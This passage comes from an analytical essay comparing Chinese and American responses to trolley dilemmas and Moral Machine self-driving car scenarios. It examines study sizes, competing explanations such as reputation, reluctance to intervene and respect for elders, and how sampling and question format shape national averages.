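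In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova and colleagues compared Russians with a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, and the Russians endorsed sacrifice less often in all three cases. Ahlenius and Tännsjö did not find this gap between their larger Russian and American samples. The Chinese gap is much better supported than the Russian one because it has appeared in both a random sample and a very large volunteer sample.

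Jiang and Harvey quote a review of 14 studies that calls the evidence on cultural variation "rather mixed". Some of the disagreement comes from studies too small to detect a gap of this size. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) compared 35 students at Princeton with 41 at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Each student read 24 stories in which killing one person would save several. In one story, the crew of a damaged submarine will suffocate unless someone opens a hatch that will crush an unconscious colleague. Some students read a version in which they shove the hatch open, and others a version in which they release it with a switch. The stories also varied in whether the killing would save the student's own life and whether the victim would have died anyway.

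Averaging the approval rates that Moore and colleagues give for each kind of story produces this table:

| Share who approved when | Princeton | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| the killing was direct | 55% | 44% |
| the killing was indirect | 65% | 56% |
| it also saved the student | 67% | 54% |
| it saved only other people | 53% | 46% |
| the victim would have died anyway | 69% | 56% |
| the victim would otherwise have lived | 51% | 44% |

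All three features moved the two groups in the same direction, so the agreement between the countries extends beyond the trolley cases. Moore and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of culture on how often people approved, and Gold and colleagues cite the study as a null result. But the Hong Kong students approved less often in all eight kinds of story, by 10 points on average. The 95% confidence interval for that gap, calculated from the test statistic, runs from about −1 to 21 points. The study is therefore compatible with no difference or with one almost as large as the gap on Switch in the 42-country survey. Hong Kong is also a doubtful stand-in for mainland China, since it ranked four places higher in that survey.

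Gold and colleagues mention another null result, from an experiment by Mikhail (2011) on whether turning the trolley is permissible. His Chinese participants had emigrated to the United States and answered in English, so their answers are weak evidence about people in China.

The evidence on the ranking is more consistent. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published experiments, including some with trolley cases. It drew on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and each experiment was run on about half of the samples. Awad and colleagues analysed the trolley answers from 19 of the countries. Respondents accepted Switch more often than Loop in 17 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. In the other two, respondents accepted Loop slightly more often, but the typical sample there was only 39 people per case. If the true acceptance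 rates were 81% for Switch and 72% for Loop, two separate groups of 39 people would give the wrong order about one time in six, so two reversals are unsurprising. The difference between Loop and Footbridge was significant in 16 of the 19 countries.

### Personal force and intention in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues took American experiments from 2009 and repeated them in 45 countries. The experiments separate the effect of pushing someone from the effect of using a person as a means. The 27,502 participants included 1,677 people in China and 3,611 in the United States.

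The first experiment varied only whether the killer used physical force. A man called Joe can stop the trolley by dropping a workman carrying a heavy backpack onto the track. In one version he pushes the workman with a pole, and in the other he opens a trap door with a switch. On a scale of acceptability from 1 to 9, participants rated the push lower than the trap door by 0.85 points in the Eastern group of countries, 1.10 in the Southern group and 0.59 in the Western group. Before exclusions, 43% of the Eastern participants were from China, so the Eastern result applies to China more directly than most findings about "the East" do.

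The second experiment added a case called Obstacle Collide. Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a workman to his death on the way. He uses force, but the workman falls beside the track and his body stops nothing. Together with the familiar cases, this covers every combination:

| | The death is a means | The death is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Footbridge | Obstacle Collide |
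| No personal force | Loop | Switch |

Force lowered Western participants' ratings by 1.23 points more when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. The difference was 1.00 point in the Southern group, where the evidence fell just short of the researchers' threshold for "strong", and close to zero in the Eastern group.

The Eastern sample was too small for this result to show a cultural difference. Bago and colleagues dropped people who failed attention checks, found the material confusing or already knew such dilemmas, which removed 81% of all participants. Only 323 Eastern participants remained in this part of the study, although the plan called for 1,800. When the researchers put back the people who knew the dilemmas, the Eastern estimate rose to 0.85 but remained inconclusive. When they excluded nobody, they found strong evidence for the effect in the East too. The Eastern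 results for a parallel set of stories about a speedboat were inconclusive in all of these analyses. It is still unclear whether Chinese respondents combine force and intention in the way Americans do.

Gawronski and Ng write that participants in all 45 countries preferred sacrifice in Switch to sacrifice in Footbridge. Bago and colleagues pool the countries into three groups in the tests they report, and the difference is clear in all three. The claim is less certain for single countries, since Lebanon, for example, contributed only 20 people.

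Bago and colleagues also expected people in more collectivist countries to accept sacrifice less often, on the theory that they feel more empathic concern, but found no evidence of this. The result is only weak evidence against collectivism as an explanation for the gap between China and the United States, because their measure of collectivism is poor. It scores countries by their distance from the United States, and the supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* gives China and Britain the same score, 0.075, so the measure can't do much to explain why those two countries' answers differ.

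Individuals who agreed more with statements such as "Winning is everything" and "Competition is the law of nature" found sacrifice more acceptable. Psychologists call this outlook vertical individualism. It concerns competition and status more than independence from others.

### From a shared ranking to shared cognition

Awad and colleagues attribute the shared ranking to basic cognitive processes. They reason that the more varied the countries in which a pattern holds, the harder it is to explain by anything particular to their cultures. This explanation lacks direct evidence, as Jiang and Harvey point out, and the three cases are also badly suited to revealing differences in how people think.

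Each case keeps whatever was objectionable about the one before. Loop adds the use of a person as a means, and Footbridge adds the push. Anyone who dislikes either feature, and doesn't count the other in a case's favor, will never prefer a later case to an earlier one. A population will therefore produce the standard ranking as long as some of its members object to using a person and some object to pushing, whatever the proportions.

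In each of two hypothetical countries, 20 people out of 100 never endorse sacrifice and 50 always do. In the first country, 25 of the remaining 30 object only to using a person as a means, and 5 object only to personal force. In the second, those last two numbers are reversed.

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Obstacle Collide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly object to using a person | 80% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
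| Mostly object to force | 80% | 75% | 50% | 55% |

People in both countries find Switch more acceptable than Loop, and Loop more acceptable than Footbridge. They disagree about whether it is worse to use someone without touching him or to knock him aside by accident. This disagreement appears only when the fourth case is included, so the other three alone would suggest a shared moral outlook. Bago and colleagues had too few Eastern participants for the comparison involving the fourth case.

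On average, acceptance fell by 9 points from Switch to Loop and by 21 from Loop to Footbridge, so the push seems to matter more than the use of a person. The funnel plots suggest that the smaller drop is much the same everywhere but the larger one varies. The case for any common psychological core is therefore stronger for the distinction between Switch and Loop than for all three cases together.

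Even two people who give identical answers may reach them differently. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* discusses a driver who can save others either by hitting an old lady or by hitting a scaffold that collapses and kills her. People may find hitting the scaffold more acceptable because it arouses less aversion to harm, because they feel a stronger pull to save lives in that version, or both. All three explanations predict the same ranking.

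Response times can give more direct evidence of shared cognition than any ranking. Moore and colleagues measured how long their students took to respond, and separated typical response times from the long tail of slow ones, which psychologists have linked to mental conflict. In both groups the tail was longer for direct killing than for indirect killing. At Princeton it was also longer when students approved of a direct killing than when they rejected one, as if approval meant overcoming some resistance. The Hong Kong students showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. The study included only 73 students at two selective universities.

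The respondents in the 42 countries are also less varied than one might expect, because all of them could use a website in one of ten major languages. Awad and colleagues note that most people consider accidental wrongs less bad than intentional ones, a pattern that looked universal until researchers found that the distinction disappears in some small-scale societies. Bago and colleagues caution that they did not reach hunter-gatherers. The trolley ranking could fail in such societies and still hold in China and the United States, where every large survey so far has found it.

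## Explanations of the gap between Chinese and American answers

Nobody has shown why Chinese respondents endorse sacrifice less often than Americans do. The explanation with the most data behind it is concern for reputation. People who would kill one person to save five seem less trustworthy, and a bad reputation does more harm in a society where friends are hard to replace. Chinese respondents might instead be more reluctant to intervene at all, an idea that fits the data well for Japan but, so far, poorly for China. The age result from the Moral Machine is a separate puzzle, and there is little direct evidence for the usual explanation, respect for elders.

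### Reputation where friends are hard to replace

Relational mobility is how easily people can change their relationships. Yuki (2020) treats it as a feature of the social environment that can differ between countries, regions and historical periods. According to Schug (2010), various studies have found it to be lower in East Asia than in North America.

Awad and colleagues argue that people in low-mobility societies keep the same friends for life, have few chances to find others, and so take care not to alienate anyone. Endorsing sacrifice is risky in such a society. Experiments have found that people place less trust in those who endorse it and are less likely to choose them as social partners. This pressure might only stop people from voicing support for sacrifice, or it might make sacrifice morally "unthinkable" to them.

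The opposite prediction was also plausible, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. Where everyone can shop around for friends, people have to compete to be chosen, which could give them more reason to avoid looking untrustworthy. The direction of the correlation was therefore a real test of the theory, and it came out as Awad and colleagues expected. Countries with higher relational mobility endorsed sacrifice more often:

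| | All countries with mobility scores (95% interval) | Asian countries only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.59 to 0.99) |
| Loop | 0.56 (0.20 to 0.79) | 0.83 (0.05 to 0.98) |
| Footbridge | 0.64 (0.32 to 0.83) | 0.93 (0.50 to 0.99) |

The association also survived regressions that controlled for individualism, gross domestic product and religiosity.

The survey had 70,000 respondents, but in a correlation between countries each country is a single data point. The correlations in the first column have 21 degrees of freedom, which is always two fewer than the number of data points, so they rest on 23 countries. For Asia, we can work backwards from the p-values. A correlation *r* among *n* countries converts to a test statistic:

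t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

The article's p-value of 0.004 for Switch fits a sample of six countries, because *r* = 0.95 and *n* = 6 give *t* = 0.95 × 2 / 0.312 = 6.1. Five countries would have given a p-value of about 0.013, and seven about 0.001. The p-values for Loop and Footbridge also fit six countries, so the strong correlations in the second column come from six of the ten Asian countries and territories in the survey. If China isn't one of the six, these correlations are only indirect evidence about China.

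Awad and colleagues report that those few Asian countries also drive the worldwide correlation, while the other countries cluster high on both mobility and acceptance of sacrifice. Low acceptance of sacrifice is concentrated in East Asia, so anything else that East Asian societies share and most others lack would correlate with it too. Regressions on 23 countries can rule out only a few of these alternative explanations. The three rows of the table are not independent confirmations, because the same people answered all three cases.

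A correlation between countries also can't show that relational mobility affects individuals' answers. If people reject sacrifice to protect friendships they couldn't easily replace, Chinese respondents who could easily find new friends should endorse it more often than those who couldn't. Since relational mobility varies between regions, a comparison within China would be a much better test than adding a few more countries to the correlation.

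### Whether endorsing sacrifice costs trust in China and Japan

When Awad and colleagues proposed the theory, researchers had demonstrated the loss of trust only in Western societies. In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, Jin and Peng (2021) looked for something similar in China. They showed 210 college students how "LM", a student of their own age, had answered three dilemmas. Some students saw an LM who always endorsed sacrifice, and others saw one who always refused. The students then rated LM's character from 1 to 7.

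| Average rating of LM | LM refused sacrifice | LM endorsed sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 4.78 | 3.57 |
| Warm | 4.91 | 3.79 |
| Competent | 4.07 | 4.65 |

The moral penalty is large, at almost a full standard deviation. But an LM who endorsed sacrifice also seemed more competent than one who refused. In a later experiment, students prepared for a fictional job interview before answering dilemmas. Those applying for a job that called for warmth refused sacrifice more often than those applying for one that called for competence. A further experiment suggested that the students were responding to what they thought others expected of them.

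These results supply evidence that the reputation theory lacked, but they don't show that China differs from the United States. Jin and Peng cite an earlier study in which American and German participants shifted their public answers in the same way. Explaining the gap by reputation requires evidence that the same bad impression harms Chinese respondents more than American ones, or that Chinese respondents worry more about that harm, and these experiments didn't measure either.

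The trust penalty for endorsing sacrifice may also be less general than it first seemed. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, note that earlier experiments agreed with one another but used a limited set of dilemmas. In the economic games in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, people who refused sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who endorsed it, but were no more trustworthy in practice. This doesn't undermine the reputation theory, because an undeserved bad reputation can still lose someone friends.

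Evidence from Japan suggests a different version of the mechanism, in which Americans may be readier to pull the lever partly because they expect more credit for it. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) describes work by Yamamoto and Yuki in which Japanese respondents expected a less favorable reputation from pulling the lever than Americans did.

Jiang and Harvey asked English and Chinese participants to estimate, for each dilemma, how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, and then how likely they would be to carry it out themselves. Both groups expected others to accept the sacrifice more readily than they themselves would perform it. The difference was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less likely to act in the Switch-type cases, although the overall effect of culture was not statistically significant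 (p = 0.075).

Jiang and Harvey conclude that the Chinese participants were more influenced by what others would think, but a simple reluctance to be the one who acts explains the results at least as well. Their conclusion is strange because people influenced by others' opinions should be about as willing to act as they expect others to be accepting, and the gap between the two was larger among the Chinese participants than among the English ones. The conclusion could still be right, since disapproval from 40 people in 100 may be enough to stop someone who can't risk losing any friends.

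### Reluctance to intervene and the CNI model

The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review, can tell apart the three possible reasons for refusing sacrifice that trolley surveys mix together. Its name stands for consequences, norms and inaction, and it needs four versions of each story. In one set, the participant is the director of a hospital where a student volunteer has caught a rare virus:

- **Action forbidden, benefits larger.** The virus is deadly to children and old people. A medicine would stop it from spreading, but its side effects would kill the student.
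- **Action forbidden, costs larger.** The medicine would still kill the student, but the virus only causes stomach cramps.
- **Action required, benefits larger.** The student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to go home for treatment, which risks spreading stomach cramps.
- **Action required, costs larger.** Letting her out would save her, but it risks spreading a virus that is deadly to children and old people.

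Trolley cases all have the structure of the first version. The other three make it possible to tell why someone refuses in the first.

The model has three parameters between 0 and 1, arranged in a tree. With probability *C*, the answer follows the consequences, which means acting only if the benefits are larger than the costs. Otherwise, with probability *N*, it follows the norm, which means acting if action is required and not acting if it is forbidden. If the answer follows neither, it is to do nothing with probability *I* and to act with probability 1 − *I*. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* describes these as considerations people go through in sequence, but Gawronski and Ng stress that the parameters describe patterns of answers without implying anything about mental steps.

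In a trolley-type case, there are two routes to acting. Either the consequences decide, or neither they nor the norm decides and the respondent leans towards action:

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

For an invented population with C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, this gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.51, so 51% endorse sacrifice. Changing any one parameter can lower that to 38%. The table shows how often each population would act in the four versions.

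| | Forbidden, benefits larger | Forbidden, costs larger | Required, benefits larger | Required, costs larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 51% | 21% | 79% | 49% |
| More reluctant to act (I = 0.8) | 38% | 8% | 66% | 36% |
| More attached to norms (N = 0.76) | 38% | 8% | 92% | 62% |
| Less moved by consequences (C = 0.12) | 38% | 26% | 74% | 62% |

A trolley survey records only the first column, where the last three populations look identical.

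Two comparisons between East Asia and the United States have used the model. In one, with 392 participants, Japanese online workers preferred inaction more strongly than American ones and were less sensitive to consequences, but the two groups did not differ in their sensitivity to norms. The researchers had expected Japanese participants to score higher on all three parameters because they would see themselves as more interdependent with others, but measured interdependence did not predict any of the three.

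The other comparison included China, using new data from 411 Chinese students and Japanese online workers and existing data from 201 American online workers. The Japanese again preferred inaction more than the Americans did, but the Chinese did not differ from the Americans. The groups showed no reliable differences in sensitivity to consequences, but the Americans were *more* sensitive to norms than either of the other groups.

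That last finding implies the opposite of the observed trolley gap. Sensitivity to norms lowers endorsement of sacrifice, so if the groups differ only on norms, the model predicts that Americans will endorse sacrifice less often than Chinese respondents. In the invented population above, raising *N* from 0.4 to 0.5 would lower endorsement from 51% to 47.5%. Every large trolley survey that compared the two countries found that Americans endorsed sacrifice more often.

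One study isn't enough to settle this, and it compared Chinese students with American online workers, who differ in more than nationality. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* also notes that the dilemmas were written against a Western cultural background, and some of their norms may mean less to Chinese readers. The inaction parameter is the least reliable of the three. When American participants retook the test a month later, their inaction scores correlated at only 0.41 with their earlier ones, compared with more than 0.8 for the other two parameters. The inaction measure could have missed a real difference between China and the United States, though it did detect the Japanese one.

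A Polish study of 702 people also raises some doubt about whether a general preference for inaction could produce the gap on Switch, where the Chinese and American figures are about 25 points apart. Participants who preferred inaction were less willing to push the man in Footbridge, but the preference did not reliably predict answers to Switch.

A reluctance to act outside one's role might reconcile these findings. Jin and Peng mention evidence that people in collectivist cultures are more likely to ask whether it is their place, or their duty, to act. The man in blue is a bystander with no responsibility for the switch, whereas a hospital director is supposed to make decisions about patients. Chinese respondents could therefore hold back in trolley surveys but appear no more passive than Americans in the hospital story. This is speculation, but a survey could easily test it by telling half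 the respondents that the man in blue is the signalman on duty.

Hashimoto and colleagues have the most direct evidence that people can refuse for reasons other than a rule against killing, although their participants were Japanese. They asked 119 female undergraduates whether they should pull the lever in a Switch-type case. With five seconds to answer, 52.9% said yes. The share fell to 43.7% with no time limit and to 37.0% after about five minutes of discussion in small groups. At all three stages, students were more likely to refuse if they agreed that they did not want to be responsible for harming the one person. Agreement with statements about the person's dignity and rights mostly made no difference once the researchers took the other attitudes into account.

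Everyone answered in the same order, so the discussion may not have caused the last drop. The responsibility scale is also too close to what it is supposed to explain, since one item is the statement that the respondent cannot sacrifice someone on the basis of a personal decision. Still, calling these refusals "deontological" looks like a mistake, as Hashimoto and colleagues suggest.

### Respect for elders

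In the Moral Machine's age scenes, someone dies whichever way the car goes, so reluctance to sacrifice doesn't obviously explain China's weak preference for sparing the young. The Moral Machine article suggests that collectivist cultures emphasise the respect due to older people. In China, the relevant tradition is filial piety, the Confucian duty to honour and look after one's parents. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, which compares Chinese and American participants, identifies closeness and status as the basic dimensions of people's duties to one another in Confucian culture. The country rankings partly fit this explanation, since China, South Korea and Japan all have a Confucian heritage and rank near the bottom for sparing the young.

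But the filial explanation has a weakness, because people owe filial duties to their own parents and grandparents, and the old man on the crossing is a stranger. Courtesy towards elderly strangers is part of the same tradition, but letting a child die for one is far more extreme than giving up a seat on the bus. A general deference to status should also have raised China's preference for sparing executives over homeless people, which is slightly weaker than the American one, though wealth is a poor stand-in for Confucian status. Vietnam also has a Confucian heritage, yet its players' answers were among those closer to the American pattern.

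China also ranks 113th for sparing the larger group. Respect for elders would not explain this, because it has nothing to do with the number of people saved. An explanation that covered both this and the age result would be more attractive, especially since the preferences for sparing the young and sparing the larger group tend to go together across countries.

A country can show a weak preference for the young even if nobody there favours the old. Suppose that 70% of choices in a country spare the younger group. This could happen if 30 people in 100 always spare the older group out of respect and the other 70 always spare the younger. It could also happen if 40 always spare the younger group and 60 think age is irrelevant and choose on some other basis, which splits their answers evenly. Only the first case involves a norm of putting elders first.

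These possibilities would produce different patterns in how individual visitors answered the two age scenes in a full session. In the first country, every visitor would answer both scenes the same way, and 30% would spare the older group both times. In the second, 30% would answer the two scenes differently, and only 15% would spare the older group both times. Real answers wouldn't match either pattern exactly, because traffic lights and other details also affect them, but comparing each visitor's two answers could show which country China resembles more.

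Another test would use the scenes that set children against non-elderly adults. If respect for elders explains the gap between China and the United States, the gap should be large when an elderly person is in danger and small when the choice is between a boy and a man. The national age figure combines both kinds of scene, so this test would need a separate figure for each.

### Values, voice and action

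Chinese visitors to the Moral Machine approved of sacrifice on Switch far less often than visitors from the Western countries, even though they answered on their own devices with no friends looking on. If Chinese respondents were hiding private approval to protect their reputations, the gap should shrink when nobody is watching. So if reputation is the cause, many respondents have probably come to believe in the caution themselves, and the gap is in values rather than in what people are willing to say. Jin and Peng's interview experiments show that Chinese students do adjust their answers to an audience. To find out how much of the national gap comes from such adjustment, researchers would need to randomly assign Chinese and American respondents to answer in public or in private.

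If reluctance to intervene explains the gap, the two populations would differ in their willingness to act rather than in their values. A respondent might think it better for the five to survive and still not want to be the person who kills the one. The case of the man who is already falling off the footbridge would test this explanation. A reluctant population should let him fall more often than other people would, and so appear more "utilitarian", whereas a population attached to the rule against killing should catch him more often. But values and willingness to act are hard to separate here, because "it is not my place to decide who dies" can be a moral conviction.

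Of the three explanations, only the filial one starts from a difference in values. If it is wrong because many Chinese respondents ignore age, the gap would still reflect a difference in values, but the value would be equal treatment of young and old, which many Americans would also recognise.

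## How samples and question format shape the national averages

Moral Machine visitors chose to come to the site, and in each car scene they had to pick one side, with no option to treat both equally. The gap between Chinese and American answers on sacrifice doesn't depend on who visited, because a survey of randomly selected people found a gap about as large. The gap on age is smaller and more doubtful. Differences between the two samples could account for much of it, and most Americans say cars should treat young and old equally when a survey offers that option.

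### Who answered

About 20,000 of the 70,000 people in the trolley study filled in an optional survey about themselves. Of these respondents, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% were college-educated, and Awad and colleagues put the share of young, college-educated men at 36%. They also leaned left and were mostly secular. Participants volunteered for the study and then chose whether to fill in the survey, so these figures only approximate the makeup of the full sample.

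The article gives these figures for all 42 countries together, so they don't show how typical the Chinese respondents were of China. They may have been less typical of their country than the American respondents were of theirs. China has a smaller share of college graduates among adults than the United States, and in the late 2010s a larger share of its population was offline. Chinese visitors also had to come across a website run by an American university. For the car scenes, Awad and colleagues suggest that people of higher status were overrepresented, especially in countries with high income inequality, and that this may help explain why respondents there were more willing to spare people of higher status.

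The site assigned visitors to countries by IP address, which shows where a device connects to the internet, not where its owner grew up. A Chinese student in Boston counted as American. Someone in Shanghai using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, counted as a visitor from the server's location. Random errors like these make two countries look more alike than they are, so they can't explain a gap. Selective errors could widen it, for example if the Chinese visitors with the most international outlook were also the most likely to use a VPN.

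### Reweighting a skewed sample

Researchers often correct a skewed sample by *post-stratification*, which means giving more weight to the kinds of people the sample has too few of:

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

In an invented country, graduates are 20% of adults but 75% of the visitors to a website:

| | Share of visitors | Share of adults | Weight | Endorse sacrifice |
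|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 75% | 20% | 0.27 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 25% | 80% | 3.2 | 50% |

The unweighted average is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65%, and reweighting changes it to 0.20 × 70 + 0.80 × 50 = 54%. If a second country had the same visitors and answers, but graduates made up 40% of its adults, its reweighted average would be 58%. The website would show 65% for both countries, even though their reweighted averages differ by 4 points.

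The correction works only if the non-graduates who visited the site think like the non-graduates who didn't. If only 40% of all non-graduates in the first country would endorse sacrifice, and those who visited the site were unusual, the true national figure would be 46%, but no reweighting of the site's data would reveal it.

Awad and colleagues tried post-stratification on the car scenes, but only for American respondents who had taken the optional survey. They divided people into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared the size of each cell with census data covering about 15 million people. Twenty cells had no Moral Machine respondents, but these held less than 4% of the people in the census data. Reweighting noticeably changed only the preference for sparing pedestrians. The five strongest preferences, which include sparing the young and sparing the larger group, barely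 changed and stayed in the same order.

This is mildly reassuring about the American averages but provides little evidence about the Chinese ones. Chinese graduates and non-graduates may disagree more than American ones do, in which case the same skew would distort the Chinese averages more. The assumption that visitors resemble non-visitors is also harder to believe where visitors are a smaller share of the population. The exercise didn't cover the trolley cases.

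Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to repeat the analysis for each of the other 129 countries. They treated their respondents as representative of a "population of interest", the tech-savvy people most likely to buy self-driving cars. That makes sense for a carmaker but doesn't help someone who wants to know what the Chinese public thinks.

Sample composition seems to matter less for the broad direction of preferences. When the researchers split respondents worldwide by age, gender, income, education, politics and religiosity, each of the nine preferences had the same direction in every group.

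### Chinese respondents recruited in other ways

The random survey in *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas* is the best check on the website's trolley figures. Its American and Chinese percentages for two of the cases appear in later papers:

| | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, random samples | 52% | 81% | 29 points |
| Switch, website visitors | 58% | probably in the eighties | about 25 points |
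| Footbridge, random samples | 22% | 39% | 17 points |
| Footbridge, website visitors | 32% | probably above 49% | at least 17 points |

In both countries, website visitors were more willing than randomly chosen people to push the large person, by about 10 points in China and probably at least that much in the United States. This is expected from a young sample, since younger people tend to accept this kind of sacrifice more. But if volunteering raises the figures by similar amounts in both countries, the gap between them barely changes.

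Gold, Colman and Pulford point out in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* that the random survey's translations didn't match, which they think makes the results hard to interpret. Chinese respondents judged whether flipping the switch was "morally permissible", while Americans and Russians judged whether the person "should" flip it.

The mismatch probably makes the gap look too small, though. Jiang and Harvey describe an experiment in which participants judged someone else's choice. The share who favoured acting was lower than, or about the same as, the share who thought it permissible. A Chinese version with "should" would therefore probably have produced a figure of 52% or lower.

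Smaller studies find a gap that comes and goes with the question. Gold and colleagues gave a Switch-type story about a train to 55 British and 45 Chinese participants, mostly students at a British university, each in their own language:

| | British | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Would pull the lever | 76% | 64% |
| Think pulling it would be morally wrong | 45% | 36% |
| Average rating, from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right) | 4.18 | 4.31 |

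The Chinese participants were less willing to pull the lever but no more inclined to call it wrong. Because the sample was so small, the 95% interval for the 12-point gap in willingness runs from about −6 to 30 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain and there may be no gap at all. Questions about acting and questions about wrongness could give different results because some people would do something they consider wrong. The British percentages add up to well over 100, so at least a fifth of the British participants said both that they would pull the lever and that doing so would be morally wrong. The Chinese percentages don't imply any such overlap. Some of the difference in willingness may come from the British participants who gave both answers.

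Jiang and Harvey's Chinese sample had 62 women and 30 men, nearly the reverse of the website's gender split. Its average age was 27, and 95% had a degree. The Chinese participants gave lower answers than the English ones in the Switch-type cases, but the two groups hardly differed in the Footbridge-type ones. The separate tests for each type of case overstate the certainty because they treat 752 answers from 188 people as if they came from 752 people. The test of whether the gap is larger for Switch than for Footbridge avoids this mistake and was significant (p = 0.018). The random survey also found a larger gap for Switch (29 points) than for Footbridge (17 points).

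### When respondents can ask for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine's forced choice may make people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. The participants answered questions about eight of the nine Moral Machine attributes, one at a time. For example, they chose whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. A random half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

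When respondents had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about the number of lives.

The 87.7% figure suggests how much format matters. Even in the countries that most favored women, respondents to the car scenes spared the women's side only about two thirds of the time, judging by the axes in the Moral Machine supplement. A single question about women and men records which way someone leans, however slightly. In a detailed scene, respondents also consider traffic lights, passengers and swerving, which often outweigh a slight preference.

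Bigman and Gray considered whether participants liked the third option simply because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. They repeated the questions with 843 Americans, rewording that option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

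In a further study, 993 Americans chose between two cars to allow on the road. One based its decisions on features of the situation, such as the number of lives. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes, but this is weak evidence of views on age alone, because anyone who wanted cars to save children had to vote for a car that also discriminated by status.

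### The Moral Machine authors' reply

In their reply, Awad and colleagues say that "treat equally" sounds better than it should, since the option could just as accurately be described as the car killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They add that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions when Bigman and Gray used less favourable wording. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't overturn the result for age, because even a 27-point fall from about 80% would leave a small majority in favour of equal treatment.

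They also argue that visitors who thought age irrelevant were free to ignore it, for example by always sparing whoever had the green light. If everyone had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the data. But people can want a car to ignore age and still save the child when they have to choose. Suppose that 80% of Moral Machine visitors would have picked equal treatment if they could, and the other 20% always spared the younger group. For the younger group to survive in 74.5% of scenes, the worldwide figure, the people who favoured equality would have to spare it about 68% of the time:

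0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 68% ≈ 74.5%

So the two results are compatible. The forced choice may mostly measure how people use age to break a tie when they would rather decide on some other basis.

The reply's best evidence comes from a page that visitors could open after their 13 scenes. It had nine sliders, including one with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and putting a slider in the middle meant giving the two sides equal weight. The reply reports the positions chosen by 585,531 users. Here is how the main results compare across the formats:

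| | Car scenes | Option to treat equally | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | strong preference | the only question where equality didn't come first | strong preference |
| Younger people | strong preference | about 80% for equality | strong preference |
| People crossing legally | strong preference | depends on the wording | strong preference |
| Higher status | clear preference | large majority for equality | midpoint most common |
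| Women | weak preference | over 90% for equality | midpoint most common |

The sliders were biased towards agreeing with the Moral Machine's results, because each one started at a position that the software had estimated from the user's own choices in the scenes. People who had spared the young, for example, found the slider already on that side. More than 99% of users moved at least one of the nine sliders, but it could have been any of them. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only the people who had moved the slider in question. This reduces the concern, although a starting position can still influence where people stop.

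People prefer to save more lives in every question format. The preference for saving executives over homeless people disappears in some formats, and Awad and colleagues concede that many users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. The evidence about age is conflicting. The attractive wording of "treat equally" pushes answers one way and the sliders' starting positions push them the other, so I don't think either result shows how many people want age to count.

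### What an equality option might show in China

Bigman and Gray recruited only in the United States and Britain, and the reply pools slider positions from all countries, so neither shows how Chinese respondents would use an equality option. Knowing this would help explain China's weak preference for sparing the young. More Chinese than American respondents should choose to save the elderly if respect for elders is the cause, or choose equal treatment if many Chinese respondents consider age irrelevant.

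An equality option could also widen the gap on the number of lives. When Gold and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, some of the Chinese participants who wouldn't sacrifice one for five appealed to equality. One wrote that "every life is equal to others", and another saw no evidence that five children were more valuable than one. Americans and Britons mostly didn't choose the equality option when deciding between more and fewer lives, but people who reason like these Chinese participants might.

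There is a complication, which is that Chinese respondents may be more attracted to middle options in general. Gold and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants could divert a loss of meals from five orphans to one. Asked how right or wrong this was, 31% of Chinese participants chose the exact midpoint, "neutral", compared with 4% of British participants. The size of the gap depends on what we do with these answers:

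| Judged the action right | British | Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting everyone | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| Leaving out neutral answers | 70% | 48% | 22 points |

Earlier research found that East Asians use the midpoints of rating scales more often than Westerners do, so some of these neutral answers may reflect habit rather than a moral view. A Chinese version of Bigman and Gray's experiment would need to measure that habit separately, perhaps with questions unrelated to life and death.

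### Pictures, descriptions and screens

In the car scenes, Awad and colleagues found stronger preferences among visitors who opened the written description than among those who relied on the pictures alone. But visitors chose whether to open it, and those who did may just have been more careful.

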